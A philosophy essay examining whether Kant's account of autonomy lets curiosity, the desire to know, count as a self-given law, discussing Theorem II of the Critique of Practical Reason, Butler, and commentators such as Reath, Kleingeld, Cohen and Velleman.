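By "outside", then, Kant means outside the will's own lawgiving. He says at 4:448 that reason cannot think of itself as being steered "from elsewhere" in its judgments, because the subject would then credit its judgment "not to its reason but to an impulse". So even a person's own impulses count as coming from elsewhere. This distinction has little to do with where her body ends, or with the boundary engineers draw around what a machine controls.

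Schaab notes in *Kant on Autonomy of the Will* that the alien causes of 4:446 include aspects of our empirical nature that we would ordinarily take to express who we are. He borrows an example from Korsgaard to show how a standard can come from within a person and still be external to what she is doing. Anyone who builds a house has to aim at something that will keep out the weather, or she isn't building a house at all. Whether it should also be beautiful depends on whether she cares about beauty. Her taste is her own, but the standard it sets comes from outside house-building. Curiosity, on Kant's view, is likewise a person's own but external to her willing.

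The comparison works only if willing has a standard of its own, as house-building does. In *Will, Obligatory Ends and the Completion of Practical Reason*, Reath (2011) finds in Barbara Herman the idea that the will is a power with a built-in norm, roughly that of acting for good and sufficient reasons, and he accepts this as a reading of Kant. He explains that a standard is "not alien to" the will when it is internal to the will in this sense. He contrasts this with the idea that the will is a bare power of selection, with no principle of its own, which picks among the incentives and principles that a person's psychology presents to it. If that were right, curiosity and the moral law would both be candidates for selection, and neither would have a better claim to be the will's own law.

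Reath acknowledges that someone still has to show that this norm is the moral law and that it has enough content to guide a choice, a task he calls "the holy grail" in parts of Kant scholarship. Until someone does, we know how Kant distinguished self-given laws from others, but not whether any law is self-given.

If this is what "outside" means, a prompt from someone else need not make a person's principle heteronomous. A friend might phone to remind the student that she promised to return a book. If she returns it because a license to break promises could not be a law for everyone, her principle still comes from her own will. Kant applies this even to God's commands. Kleingeld and Willaschek point out that, for Kant, we may conceive of God as commanding only "genuine duties", which bind us whether or not God commands them. Crusius is in the table because he made God's will the ground of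 duty, not merely because he thought that God had spoken.

### The objection that reason is nature too

Kant says that curiosity gives the student an alien law because it works through her constitution. A critic can reply that her reason is also part of her constitution, and that she didn't choose it any more than she chose her curiosity. Kant himself writes at 4:394–395 that nature had an aim "in assigning reason to govern our will". The critic can then ask why nature gives the law when it makes people curious but not when it makes them rational.

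In a passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that McLear discusses, Kant asks whether what we call freedom, because it resists sensory impulses, might itself be part of nature once we consider higher and more remote causes. He sets the question aside there because he thinks it makes no difference to practice. McLear argues that Kant could not do so on his mature view, because if nature ultimately determined reason, reason would not be the source of what we do.

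The objection can be read as a claim about causes, since human reason has a natural history and needs a working brain. The same is true of our ability to multiply, but a creature with a quite different nervous system would still have to find that seven times eight is fifty-six. Likewise, the validity of a practical law does not depend on what produced the person who acts on it. If Kant is right, "Don't make promises you intend to break" holds for any rational being who can make a promise, while "Study this because it fascinates you" does not. This is his answer from universal validity, and it explains why he objects at 4:425 only to a *particular* direction of human reason.

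Kant can also accept the critic's premise that reason is part of our nature. He says at 5:43 that nature in the widest sense is the existence of things under laws, and he speaks of a "supersensible nature" that rational beings have under the laws of pure reason. But he denies that all the laws we exist under have the same kind of ground.

A critic could also ask how Kant knows that the demand for universal principles isn't itself a peculiarity of human reason, like the imaginary bent for single causes. We have met no other rational beings to compare ourselves with, and even if we had, a survey of them would show only that they agreed with us. Kant derives the demand from the concept of a rational will, but he admits at 4:461 that human reason cannot explain how pure reason could move anyone to act.

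Kleingeld and Willaschek think Kant was right to stop there. They compare the moral law with the principle of non-contradiction, which Kant also regards as supreme in its own domain and as resting on nothing higher. If they are right, the critic went wrong by assuming that every law must have a giver. This answer is coherent, but the comparison is imperfect. A person who rejects the principle of non-contradiction has trouble even saying what she believes, while a person who rejects the moral law seems able to say so clearly. This leaves the moral law open to a doubt that nobody seriously has about logic.

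Another of Kant's answers is that a person is "the authentic self" (many translators write "proper self") only as an intelligence, and as a human being is only the appearance of himself (4:457). On this view, a person does not hold himself responsible for his inclinations or ascribe them to his will, but he does ascribe to it the indulgence he would show them if he let them influence his maxims at the expense of reason's laws. Kant concludes at 4:460–461 that the moral law interests us because it is valid for us, not the other way round, since it arose from our will as intelligence and so from our authentic self.

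The part about interest and validity is the stronger half of this answer because it gives a clear test for distinguishing the student's two principles. She may well take an interest in her work on the second night too, but she takes it because she thinks she ought to cultivate her mind.

The claim about the authentic self is weaker. Kant argues at 4:453 that the intelligible world has authority over the sensible world because it contains the ground of that world and its laws. But then the intelligible world also contains the ground of the student's curiosity, so the argument gives her no reason to side with one part of herself against the other. Kant also appeals, at 4:454, to the scoundrel who wishes he were honest and free of his burdensome inclinations. Some scoundrels may wish this, but the student doesn't find her curiosity burdensome and would be sorry to lose it.

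The dispute over which self gives the law also matters here, and Schaab sets out the options. If the lawgiving self is the concrete individual, with her history and tastes, it is hard to see how her law could bind her unconditionally. If it is the self as it is apart from appearances, it is a nature she shares with every other rational being, so it doesn't distinguish her from anyone else. But someone who says "this curiosity is really me" usually means that the curiosity does distinguish her. Schaab also describes a reading on which the "self" in "self-legislation" refers to nobody, and the phrase means only that the law has authority of itself. On that reading, Kant doesn't need the authentic self, and his case rests entirely on universal validity.

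This case may fail, and the moral law may be one more product of the human constitution. The student's principle on the second night would then come from nature too, as would everyone else's. But curiosity would still not be a source of self-given laws. There would be no such laws, a possibility Kant left open when he defined a practical law. Anyone who wants to count curiosity as a source of self-given laws has to find something in the desire to know that sets it apart from other desires, either in the kind of satisfaction it brings or in its connection with reason as such.

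## Why Kant puts refined and coarse pleasures in one class

Kant thought well of refined pleasures like those of the student of number theory, but he denied that they give a principle any better standing. He knew that someone might defend her on the ground that solving a problem, unlike eating cake, takes effort, improves her, and doesn't soon grow tiresome. He argues against this defense in Theorem II of the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:22) and in the Remark that follows it. His argument relies on the claim that material principles motivate us through the pleasure we expect. Commentators disagree about what he meant by this, and in its plainest sense the claim is probably false.

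### From a desired object to self-love

In Theorem II, Kant states that all material practical principles are "of one and the same kind" and come under the principle of self-love, or one's own happiness. He starts from the pleasure a person takes in the idea that something will exist. This pleasure depends on her susceptibility to it, so he assigns it to feeling and not to understanding. A student uses her understanding to relate a proof to other proofs, but whether the proof delights her is a fact about how it affects her. So the idea of the proof moves her to act only to the extent that she expects discovering it to be agreeable.

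Kant next defines happiness as a rational being's consciousness of "the pleasantness of life uninterruptedly accompanying his whole existence". Since self-love aims at happiness in this sense, he concludes that anyone who chooses something for the pleasure she expects from it acts on self-love.

The conclusion comes too quickly, because a person can choose a pleasure without considering her whole existence. In Kant's own example (*Groundwork* 4:399), a man with gout decides to eat and drink what he likes and put up with the pain, since he would rather not give up a present enjoyment for an uncertain hope of health. He follows his pleasure but neglects his happiness. Theorem II is more plausible as a claim about the sort of reason people have for acting. The man with gout and a prudent person both decide by what pleases them, although only the prudent person considers pleasure over a lifetime.

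Kant directs the theorem against a distinction common in German philosophy at the time. Wolff and his followers called a desire "higher" if it arose from the intellect and "lower" if it arose from the senses. Kant replies that all material rules place the determining ground of the will in the lower desires, and that without purely formal laws there would be no higher desire. So the student's wish to understand a proof is a lower desire, like her wish for supper, but only in the sense that it moves her through a feeling.

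### The book and the hunt

Kant is surprised that otherwise acute people classify desires by where the pleasing idea behind them comes from. He says that if an idea moves someone only by pleasing her, its origin is irrelevant and what matters is "only how much it pleases".

Kant supports this with examples of people giving up refined pleasures for coarser ones. A man returns an instructive book unread, though he will never get hold of it again, because he doesn't want to miss a hunt. He walks out of a fine speech to be on time for dinner, and leaves a rational conversation for the gaming table. He even turns away a poor man, whom he would normally enjoy helping, because he has just enough money for the theater. Kant argues that the man couldn't compare the size of these attractions if they moved him in different ways. In choosing, the man considers only how great each enjoyment is, how long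 it lasts, how easily he can get it and how often he can repeat it. People also give up coarser pleasures for refined ones, as the student does when she misses dinner for her problem.

Kant then compares pleasure to gold. A man who needs money to spend doesn't care whether the gold came from a mountain or river sand, as long as everyone accepts it at the same value. Likewise, someone who wants only to enjoy life doesn't care whether an enjoyable idea comes from the understanding or the senses.

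The argument from comparison is weaker than these examples make it seem. A family can choose between a house by the sea and a house near the grandparents without supposing that the two houses offer different amounts of some third thing. They need only an order of preference. Kant has to add that a person's order of preference reflects amounts of pleasure, which is what the comparison was supposed to prove.

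The argument also creates a problem for Kant's own view of duty. The man with just enough money for the theater might remember that he had promised the money to the beggar, and miss the play. If people could choose only between things that differ in degree, keeping the promise would have to be one more pleasure, which Kant denies. He can answer that the man does not weigh his promise against the play, because the promise determines whether he may go. With this good answer, though, Kant concedes that people can choose between considerations with no common measure.

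The remaining claim is conditional, and Kant himself writes it with an "if". If the agreeableness a man expects determines his will, it is all the same to him what kind of idea produces that agreeableness. This is convincing, since a woman who attends lectures purely for entertainment has no reason to prefer a lecture to the circus on a night when the circus is more entertaining. The examples do not show how many people are like her.

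### The pleasures of using one's powers

The passage most relevant to curiosity and mastery is in the same Remark, where Kant observes that we can take pleasure in the mere exercise of our power, in the strength of mind we feel when we overcome obstacles, and in cultivating our talents. He agrees that we "justly" call these pleasures more refined, because they are more in our power than others, do not wear out, increase our capacity to enjoy more of the same kind, and cultivate us while they delight us. The student, for example, needs only a pencil and paper, and each problem she solves prepares her to enjoy a harder one, whereas a glutton depends on his cook and is eventually full.

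Kant still denies that these pleasures determine the will "in a different way and not through sense". They are possible only because we have a feeling for such pleasure "implanted in us". Another person might have the student's talent, overcome the same obstacles and get no pleasure from it. Kant compares philosophers who overlook this to amateurs in metaphysics who imagine matter so fine that it makes them giddy, and then believe they have conceived of a spirit that is still extended in space. On his view, a very refined pleasure still moves a person by pleasing her, just as very fine matter is still matter.

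Most of the merits Kant grants refined pleasures make them better as sources of enjoyment, which is why a sensible lover of pleasure would take up mathematics before drink. Cultivation is the exception, but if the student studies because she ought to cultivate her mind, she is again acting on the principle from her second night, which does not depend on pleasure.

Kant respects Epicurus for being consistent here. As far as Kant can tell, Epicurus traced many pleasures to the higher cognitive faculties but still held that they were the same in kind as the pleasures of the coarsest senses. Kant thinks that anyone who recommends virtue for its pleasures has to agree, and he complains that his own "syncretistic age" preferred to combine contradictory principles. *Kant's Rejection of Stoic Eudaimonism* (Vazquez, 2025) gives Christian Garve, a popular philosopher who corresponded with Kant, as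 a clear example of this syncretism. Garve traced every motive to happiness, including the motive for obeying the moral law, but he thought happiness consisted above all in exercising virtue. He could fairly object that Kant's complaint relies on a narrow idea of happiness that he did not share, namely that happiness is a sum of agreeable feelings.

John Stuart Mill later argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that people who know both intellectual and bodily pleasures prefer the intellectual ones. This would undermine the comparison with gold, because gold that everyone accepts differs only in quantity. But the student's principle would still be heteronomous. Even if she enjoyed mathematics in a way that no amount of cake could match, her reason for studying would still depend on how mathematics affects her.

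Elizondo (2014) presents a harder challenge because he draws on Kant's own moral psychology. He argues that at least some pleasures are rational by nature, and that moral activity is therefore pleasant by nature. If so, not every pleasure depends on an implanted feeling. But Kant says in the Remark that reason determines the will without any intervening feeling, "not even of pleasure in the law itself". So even a rational pleasure would accompany a good will without being its determining ground. A defender of curiosity would also have to show that solving equations is reason's own activity in the way that Elizondo thinks moral action is.

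Kant describes a steward who would spend other people's money on his education. He pairs him with an acquaintance who has given false testimony and defends himself by citing a sacred duty to his own happiness. Although the steward looks like the better man, he values means only for the end they serve, so gold from his employer's safe is worth as much to him as gold from his wages, because it buys as many books. He would be just as dangerous if he wanted the knowledge for its own sake and took no pleasure in it, which suggests that pleasure is not what is wrong with his principle.

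### What "resting on pleasure" means

When Kant says that the student's principle rests on pleasure, he could mean that she wants enjoyment and the solution is her means of getting it. He could also mean that she wants the solution itself, and that pleasure explains how she came to want it. Or he could be describing how she decides when she wants several things at once. Scholars have defended versions of all three readings.

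Vazquez reports that, on the prevailing view, every motive except respect for the moral law aims at pleasure. Griffiths (1991), in *Kant's Psychological Hedonism*, says that about human beings as appearances, Kant "appears to be a thoroughgoing psychological hedonist", someone who holds that people ultimately pursue only their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain. The gold comparison supports this reading, since a man who needs money to spend wants gold only for what it will buy him.

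Other passages fit it less well. At 4:398 Kant describes people who enjoy spreading joy and have no further motive of vanity or self-interest. In a note to the Preface of the second *Critique*, he carefully defines pleasure and desire to leave open whether pleasure always comes before desire or sometimes follows it. But the note is weaker evidence than it looks, because he needs the question open for the moral case, where he thinks the feeling comes afterward. He may still have believed that pleasure comes first in all other cases.

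Andrews Reath challenged the prevailing view in *Hedonism, Heteronomy, and Kant's Principle of Happiness* (1989; reprinted in *Agency and Autonomy in Kant's Moral Theory*, 2006). He distinguishes the pleasure that gives rise to a desire from the object of the desire. The student may want the solution because such things have pleased her, without wanting it for the sake of pleasure. He takes the principle of happiness to represent a structure that all non-moral choices share, so self-love is not a hidden goal behind her curiosity. On his reading, she acts on self-love in the sense that her reasons come from what she happens to like.

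Vazquez cites a detailed reply to Reath by Johnson (2005), and a critic can also find much support in the Remark itself. The man who leaves for the hunt seems to consider only how much enjoyment he will get. Reath's defenders can point out that Kant ascribes this attitude to "the man who cares only for the enjoyment of life", and that people who act on a desire need not all be like him. But Kant uses the example to support a theorem about all material principles, so he can hardly have meant it to describe only one unusual character.

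Barbara Herman also denies that, for Kant, all non-moral action aims at pleasure. In a review of Herman's *Moral Literacy* (2007), Martin summarizes her essay on the subject as saying that Kant was worried about how a person without a moral principle would choose. Such a person's only principle would be to get the most pleasure, and even that would give her no basis for sticking to the means to a pleasant life when something else attracted her more strongly at the moment. The man with gout is in this position. Martin also describes Herman as embracing Kant's hedonism about non-moral motives. Her denial and this hedonism can both hold if the hedonism concerns how a person chooses among her desires rather than what each desire is for.

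In *The Will and its Objects*, Herman (2007) interprets the pleasure in Kant's theory of desire as a "toward-relation", a way of being drawn to something one has in mind. A hungry person who smells newly baked bread is drawn to it and so comes to desire it. Someone who sees that a stranger needs help can also be drawn to helping, but her recognition of the need comes first and produces the pleasure. Herman distinguishes both cases from acting for the sake of pleasure. On this account, the claim that the student's principle rests on pleasure means little more than that the problem attracted her before any principle did. This reading makes Kant's psychology much more believable, but it fits poorly with his questions about how long an enjoyment lasts and how often one can repeat it.

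Iain Morrisson's *Kant and the Role of Pleasure in Moral Action* (2008) defends the hedonist interpretation. In his review, Louden explains that Morrisson finds "a form of hedonism" in Kant's account of how desires form, mainly in the works on anthropology. In Morrisson's view, people still freely choose the maxims they act on, even when their senses affect them. He also holds that respect for the moral law is a feeling that moves people much as ordinary feelings do, except that it does not come from susceptibility to an object of the senses. If he is right, feeling moves the student on both of her nights, and the nights differ in where the feeling comes from. Louden objects that this emphasis on pleasure covers only half of respect, which begins as pain when the law humbles our self-conceit (5:73).

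Commentators also disagree about how Kant understands happiness. Hildt (2020), in *Kants Hedonismus*, argues that Kant rejects hedonism as a foundation for morality but accepts it as an account of what people seek in a happy life. Pendlebury (2025), in *The Kantian's Desire*, describes happiness as the systematic satisfaction of a person's inclinations, a "big end with little ends in it". The student's solution would be one of her little ends, along with seeing her friends and getting some sleep, and she would have to fit them together over time. Pendlebury grants that Kant associates happiness with pleasure, but denies that this commits him to the view that our inclinations aim at pleasure. On Pendlebury's account, a maxim based on inclination comes under happiness simply because its object could have a place in that system.

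The hedonist reading is hard to avoid if we read the Remark at 5:22–25 on its own. Reath, Herman and Pendlebury offer Kant a better theory that also fits some of his other texts, but he does not seem to have had it clearly in mind when he wrote the Remark.

### Butler's objection

Joseph Butler (1692–1752), an English bishop and philosopher, had already attacked the idea that all desire is a form of self-love in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that hunger is a desire for food, not for the pleasure of eating. Eating pleases us because we have an appetite for food, and without that appetite we would enjoy eating no more than swallowing a stone. The pleasure therefore presupposes the desire and cannot be its object. Butler distinguished particular desires such as hunger from self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, which gives a person nothing to pursue unless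 they also have particular desires.

The student's case fits this well. She is delighted to find the solution because she wanted it, and a roommate who never cared could read the same page and feel nothing. Suppose someone offered her a drug that would give her exactly the satisfaction of solving the problem but leave it unsolved. If she were after the satisfaction, she should take the drug, but more likely she would feel cheated. People also want answers that they expect to hurt. A woman may be determined, for example, to find out whether her late father had a second family.

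A hedonist can reply that this woman wants relief from the discomfort of uncertainty, and sometimes that is true. But if he redescribes every motive this way, whatever the person says and does, he makes his theory true by definition and can no longer learn anything from her case.

Butler's argument has a limit, because some pleasures need no earlier desire, and he was wrong if he thought otherwise. The scent of a lime tree can please a passerby who wasn't wanting anything of the kind. Such a pleasure can also start a desire, as when a pupil bored by number theory enjoys one elegant proof and goes looking for another. Her pleasure came first, as Kant's theory requires, but it doesn't follow that she is now looking for pleasure, any more than a man who first liked his friend for her jokes must want only jokes from her. Butler was therefore still right to distinguish wanting a thing from wanting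 to enjoy it.

Kant relies on the same distinction when he objects to Hutcheson that satisfaction at having done one's duty presupposes recognizing the duty's authority. In *Kant on Moral Satisfaction*, Walschots (2017) considers the worry that if moral action is satisfying, people might act morally only for the satisfaction, and argues that Kant answers it better than Hutcheson does. According to Vazquez, Kant finds an error of this sort in Seneca, who promised the wise a steady joy from the consciousness of their virtues. The error is to mistake a feeling that follows from the will's decision for the cause of that decision.

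One might ask why Kant did not allow the same order in non-moral cases. The philosopher John Hare makes a similar criticism. According to Moral Apologetics' summary of his *God's Command*, he argues that an accomplishment pleases us because we already think it good. Kant could answer that reason supplies the earlier commitment in the moral case, whereas in the student's case it is only a liking. That difference is real and important to him, but this answer would require him to admit that she wanted the solution before she enjoyed it, and therefore that her own pleasure was not her aim.

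### The argument without the pleasure premise

If Butler is right, Theorem II is false in its literal sense. If self-love means seeking one's own enjoyment, the student is not acting from it, and neither is a man who leaves his savings to a library that will open after his death. Kant could keep the theorem by adopting Reath's or Pendlebury's account of it, but "self-love" would then include giving up one's life for a friend out of affection, and few readers would understand the word that way.

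Without the premise about pleasure, Kant would also lose a simple account of what opposes morality. At 5:35 he calls making one's own happiness the determining principle of the will "the direct opposite of the principle of morality". The heteronomous principles would then be a varied group, including love of truth, hatred of a rival and devotion to a football club, and many of them would have little to do with the agent's enjoyment. A person can ruin her own happiness for any of these and still act on a material principle.

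Theorem I, that no material principle can be a practical law, is much less vulnerable. Kant words its proof in terms of pleasure, but the argument from contingency works equally well if we replace "be pleased by" with "desire". He nearly makes this substitution at 5:34, where his objection to the sympathetic man's principle is that not every rational being has the same want. That objection would hold even if the want were entirely for other people's good. The substitution would also let us ask whether the theorem applies to an artificial agent without first deciding whether the agent's reward signal is a pleasure.

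Refined and coarse desires therefore still belong in one class, because some rational being might lack either kind. This is not the reason that the examples of the hunt and the gold suggest. "Study number theory, because you want the answer" and "dine well, because you like good food" each depend on such a desire, and it makes no difference that one is for knowledge and the other for enjoyment. Proving that curiosity is disinterested does little to set it apart. Its defender would have to show that no being could reason without wanting to know.

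## Whether the desire to know belongs to reason itself

Kant sometimes writes as if no being could reason without wanting to know. He attributes interests, needs and even a drive for knowledge to human reason, and he thinks that one pleasure of discovery has a basis valid for everyone. These passages are the best case for making curiosity an exception. If the desire to know came from reason itself, it would not depend on an implanted feeling that some rational beings might lack.

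### Reason's interest and its need

At 5:119–120, Kant defines the interest of a mental faculty as a principle containing the condition for exercising it. Reason's speculative (theoretical) interest is to know objects up to the highest a priori principles. Its practical interest is to determine the will with regard to its complete end. Kant adds that avoiding contradiction is not one of reason's interests, since a being has to do that to have reason at all. Someone with very few beliefs, all of them consistent, would therefore have to learn more to satisfy reason's theoretical interest.

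Kant opens the *Critique of Pure Reason* by describing questions that reason's own nature prescribes and that human reason can neither dismiss nor answer. *Kant on the Necessity of Metaphysics* (2008) traces these questions to a pattern in how people explain things. Whenever one fact explains another, it makes sense to ask what explains the first. A student of number theory who learns why an equation has no whole-number solutions can then ask what explains that answer. The pattern leads eventually to what Kant calls the unconditioned, which would explain everything else and need no explanation itself. But the paper disputes Kant's assumption that reason must have this structure, although philosophers have conceived of it that way since Plato. If the paper is right, a being could reason well and be content to stop after a few answers.

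Kant also thinks that a need of reason can entitle us to assume an answer to a question when nobody can prove or disprove it. One example in his essay *What Does it Mean to Orient Oneself in Thinking?* (1786) is whether an intelligent author lies behind the order of nature. Thomas Wizenmann objected that a man in love with a beauty of his own invention could then conclude that she exists. Kant agreed that a need based on inclination proves nothing, even for the person who has it (5:143), but he insisted that the need he had in mind came from the moral law and was valid for everyone.

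So the source of a need matters here, whereas in the example of the book and the hunt Kant held that the source of a pleasing idea makes no difference. A defender of curiosity can use this contrast to argue that the student is responding to a need that reason itself creates, rather than weighing one more pleasure against her supper.

### Whether reason can need anything

In *The Conative Character of Reason in Kant's Philosophy* ("conative" means having to do with striving), Kleingeld (1998) examines what this talk of needs could mean. Taken literally, it conflicts with Kant's view that all feeling belongs to the senses. Kant seems to notice the problem in a footnote to the essay on orientation (8:139), which begins, in Kleingeld's translation, "Reason does not feel; it sees its lack". He goes on to explain that reason produces the feeling of a need through a drive for knowledge, which implies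 that the feeling belongs to the human being rather than to reason.

Kleingeld finds two difficulties with that account. First, a being could have the idea of a complete system of knowledge, realize that its own knowledge was incomplete, and not care. Without a further desire, it would feel no need to complete its knowledge. Second, Kant never says whether the drive for knowledge belongs to reason. If the drive is instead a fact about human psychology, he can no longer ascribe the need to every finite rational being.

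The first difficulty for the defender of curiosity is serious, since a being may be able to reason without wanting to know. Suppose the student's roommate follows the whole proof, sees that one case is still open and goes to bed untroubled. She has made no mistake in logic, and she doesn't believe that the theorem has been proved, so it is hard to say what rule of reason she has broken.

Kleingeld treats the needs as more than decoration, because Kant's argument depends on them where evidence runs out, and she can find no way to restate it without words like "need" or "interest". She suggests that they are symbols in Kant's technical sense, which rest on a likeness between relations rather than between things. Kant says, for example, that a hand mill can symbolize an absolute monarchy, although a king looks nothing like a mill. Likewise, reason would stand to its guiding ideas as an organism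 stands to whatever satisfies its needs. Kleingeld offers this as a reading that Kant's philosophy allows, and grants that he may have had no settled view. The reading gives the defender of curiosity little help, since an analogy with hunger does not show that reason literally wants anything.

Alix Cohen, in *Rational Feelings*, defends a more literal reading. In her view, feeling tracks how a person's mental activity is going, so whatever hinders the activity is painful and whatever helps it is pleasant. Reason aims at a complete system of knowledge and always falls short, which we feel as a need. This discomfort drives us to keep inquiring. Sometimes we succeed in bringing separate laws of nature under a single principle and feel pleasure, but then the need returns. Cohen compares these feelings to respect for the moral law, which Kant also thought reason produces, and says we could call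 them "autonomous feelings".

Cohen presents her account as an answer to Kleingeld, and it explains how someone already trying to systematize her knowledge could feel frustrated. But Cohen says that the gap produces a feeling of need "when it is combined with a drive to cognize". The roommate lacks that drive, and the account does not show that she must have it. Cohen also argues only that the feeling justifies us in using reason's ideas as guides while we inquire. This is narrower than a defense of curiosity, and it does not follow that a decision to inquire rests on a law.

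Kleingeld notes that only finite beings can have needs and interests in Kant's sense, so an all-knowing being would have neither this need nor curiosity. The defender can fairly reply that the moral law also takes the form of an "ought" only for beings who can fall short of it, and that an all-knowing being might be what reason's theoretical interest requires the rest of us to become. It would be harder to answer Karl Leonhard Reinhold, an early follower of Kant. *Reason's Changing Needs* contrasts Kant's belief that reason's needs never change with Reinhold's view that they vary with time and circumstances. If Reinhold was right, the wish for a complete system might belong to one period of philosophy, and no law for all rational beings could rest on it.

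### The pleasure of discovery

The introduction to the *Critique of Judgement* (1790) contains better evidence for the defender, because Kant there connects inquiry with both a universally valid pleasure and a self-given law. He is discussing reflective judgment, the ability to find a general rule for particular cases when none is given. A naturalist uses it when she sorts unfamiliar beetles without an existing classification.

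The naturalist has to assume that the beetles fall into some order she can grasp, or she would have no reason to compare them. Experience can't prove this assumption beforehand, since nature might have been too varied for any human mind to sort. She also can't impose the order on nature. Kant concludes that judgment "prescribes, not to nature (autonomy), but to itself (heautonomy) a law" (5:185–186, in J. H. Bernard's translation). "Heautonomy" comes from the Greek for "of oneself" and means giving a law only to oneself. Under this law, we must treat nature as if its particular laws fitted together in a way suited to our understanding. Maxims such as "Nature takes the shortest way" are based on it. Kant says these maxims concern how we ought to judge, so a psychologist could not establish them by observing how people think.

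The pleasure comes from finding that the assumption holds. A physicist who discovers that one law governs both falling stones and the moon's orbit had to assume some such unity, but had no guarantee of finding it. Kant says that we rejoice in such a discovery as if it were a lucky chance, and that strictly speaking it relieves us of a want (5:184). He also thinks the pleasure has an a priori ground, valid for everyone, because the principle behind the search is a priori (5:187). He grants much less than this to the refined pleasure of exercising one's powers in Theorem II.

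Kant thinks some of this pleasure fades. We no longer take any marked pleasure in being able to divide nature into genera and species, though he is sure that people once did. Because even the most common experience depends on this order, the pleasure has gradually blended into ordinary knowledge. The learning-progress rewards that engineers compute also shrink as a task becomes familiar. But uniting two very different laws under one principle often produces an admiration that, Kant says, "does not cease" even when we know the result well.

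Even so, this law and this pleasure do not make curiosity a source of practical law. Heautonomy governs how a person thinks about nature once she is thinking about it, so the naturalist breaks no law of judgment if she sets her studies aside for a day to garden. Autonomy of the will concerns the principles on which she chooses how to spend her time.

Kant's explanation of why the pleasure is universally valid also counts against using it as a ground of the will. He says that the fit between nature and our understanding does not have "the least reference to the faculty of desire", so the pleasure is not the satisfaction of an inclination. But if the physicist makes it her maxim to seek more such discoveries because she enjoys them, she has brought in a desire. Her principle now depends on an expected satisfaction, just like the principle of someone who goes back to a good restaurant. The pleasure's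 a priori basis explains why anyone could share it, but she is still using it as her reason to act.

Kant's account in this passage also fits the student less well than it fits the physicist or the naturalist. The pleasure he describes depends on the fact that nature might, for all we know, have been impossible to unify, but a theorem of number theory could not have been otherwise.

Near the end of the second *Critique* (5:159–160), Kant discusses a similar pleasure. He recommends that teachers have children judge the morality of actions, because people come to like whatever makes them feel their powers of knowledge growing. His example is Leibniz, who examined an insect under a microscope and then put it back on its leaf because he felt he had benefited by learning from it. Yet Kant warns that enjoying such exercises "is not yet the interest in actions and in their morality itself". A child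 may love analyzing cases of honesty and still have no wish to be honest. Enjoying thought about prime numbers can hardly give a person a moral interest if even enjoying thought about the moral law doesn't.

### Inquiring because reason requires it

Kant recognizes a requirement to inquire that is independent of enjoyment. Suppose the student has a proof that delights her, then notices a tedious case she has not checked. If she works only for delight, she has good grounds to leave it and start a new problem. But reason requires her to check the case before she claims to have proved the theorem. If she checks it because reason requires it, she is no longer simply following her pleasure.

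This requirement is still conditional, since the student could escape it by making no claim about the theorem. Kant distinguishes conditional from unconditional needs of reason in the essay on orientation (8:139). Reason's theoretical need to assume a first cause arises only if we want to judge about the origin of things, whereas its practical need is unconditional because we have to judge in practical matters. In the second *Critique*, he writes that all interest is ultimately practical, and that "even that of speculative reason is conditional" and becomes complete only in reason's practical use (5:121). So the theoretical interest sets standards for an inquiry, but someone deciding whether to take up the inquiry needs a practical principle.

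On her second night, the student has such a principle. She thinks she ought to cultivate her mind, and reason's theoretical interest helps her see what a cultivated mind would do, such as connect her results rather than just collect them. The duty gives her a reason to start and the standards of inquiry guide her work, and neither depends on her fascination.

Kant also doesn't treat every wish to know as a need of reason. In a passage Cohen quotes from the first *Critique*, Kant says that an inward need drives human reason toward metaphysics, and not merely an "idle desire for extent and variety of knowledge" (B21). In the essay on orientation, he considers people who investigate whether spirits act in nature. He thinks curiosity drives this research, not a need of reason, because we can explain what happens through causes that the senses reveal. The best case from his texts that the desire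 to know belongs to reason therefore covers a demand for unity and ultimate explanation. It doesn't cover a fondness for surprises, gossip or hard puzzles, although all of these are curiosity in the ordinary sense.

Someone might reply that nobody can give up judging altogether, because any being that acts must inquire into something. To cross a road, for example, a woman has to find out whether a car is coming. But she inquires in order to get across, and a person with no interest in number theory can still cross roads. A stronger version of the reply would identify something that every agent wants to know just because she is an agent.

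### An aim that no agent could lack

J. David Velleman makes a proposal of this sort. He argues that people have a drive to make sense of themselves, and that this drive is constitutive of agency, meaning that nothing without it would be an agent. For example, a man who walks into the kitchen and forgets why he came stops in the doorway, and moves again only once he has remembered or thought of something else to do there. On Velleman's view, the wish to understand what one is doing guides all action in this way, though people usually notice it only when it goes unmet.

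Velleman uses the same idea to explain what a reason for acting is. On his view, a consideration gives someone a reason to do something if doing it would make sense in light of that consideration. He uses "make sense" as it is used in theoretical inquiry, where something makes sense to someone who can explain it. If he is right, practical reason itself depends on a desire to understand, specifically the agent's desire to understand herself.

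This proposal avoids the simplest form of Kant's argument from contingency, because no agent could lack a drive that is constitutive of agency. But Velleman has to show that all agents must share this particular drive. Even if every agent needs some motive that makes her responsive to reasons, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. Another sort of being might guide itself by a drive to complete what it has begun.

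A Kantian can reply that a principle based on the drive is still material rather than formal, even if every agent must have the drive. Singh, in *What's in an Aim?*, observes that Velleman and Paul Katsafanas, another defender of constitutive aims, tend to think of such an aim as a goal or end. Self-understanding would then be a state of affairs that the agent wants to bring about, which is how Kant defines the matter of a principle.

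Kant held that finite rational beings can't help wanting happiness, but that this wish yields no law, because what people must do to be happy varies from person to person. The aim of self-understanding has the same weakness. A man who knows he is lazy can easily make sense of staying in bed and would be baffled to find himself out running at six, while his energetic neighbor would be baffled by a morning in bed. Velleman can answer that the lazy man probably has other aims that his laziness frustrates, and that he would understand himself better if he reformed. This may be true of many lazy people, but it depends on what else they happen to want.

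The comparison with happiness is not exact, because Kant traces the wish for happiness to our being finite and needy, whereas Velleman traces the desire to know to agency itself. Kant's defenders can't object to that move in principle, since Andrews Reath also tries to derive the authority of the moral law from what willing is. The difference is that Reath's formal principle is like a rule of a game, while Velleman's aim is like the goal of one. A chess player has to move her bishops diagonally, but she also has to be trying to win, or she is not really playing.

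The aim of winning is not foreign to chess, however. Likewise, an aim built into willing would not come from outside the will, even though a principle based on it would have a matter. Kant's definition of autonomy at 4:440 would still exclude such a principle, since it requires independence from every property of the objects willed. But his complaint about an "alien impulse" would be much weaker. He seems not to have considered an aim that is internal to the will and also gives a principle its matter, because he assumed that any end that comes before the practical rule is empirical.

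Even if Velleman were right, none of this would rescue the student's principle on her first night. The drive he describes is for understanding oneself, and it doesn't favor number theory. She can make sense of staying up because she knows how much the problem fascinates her, but a gambler who knows his own habits can make equally good sense of staying at the table.

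## Whether acting on a desire of one's own can be self-government

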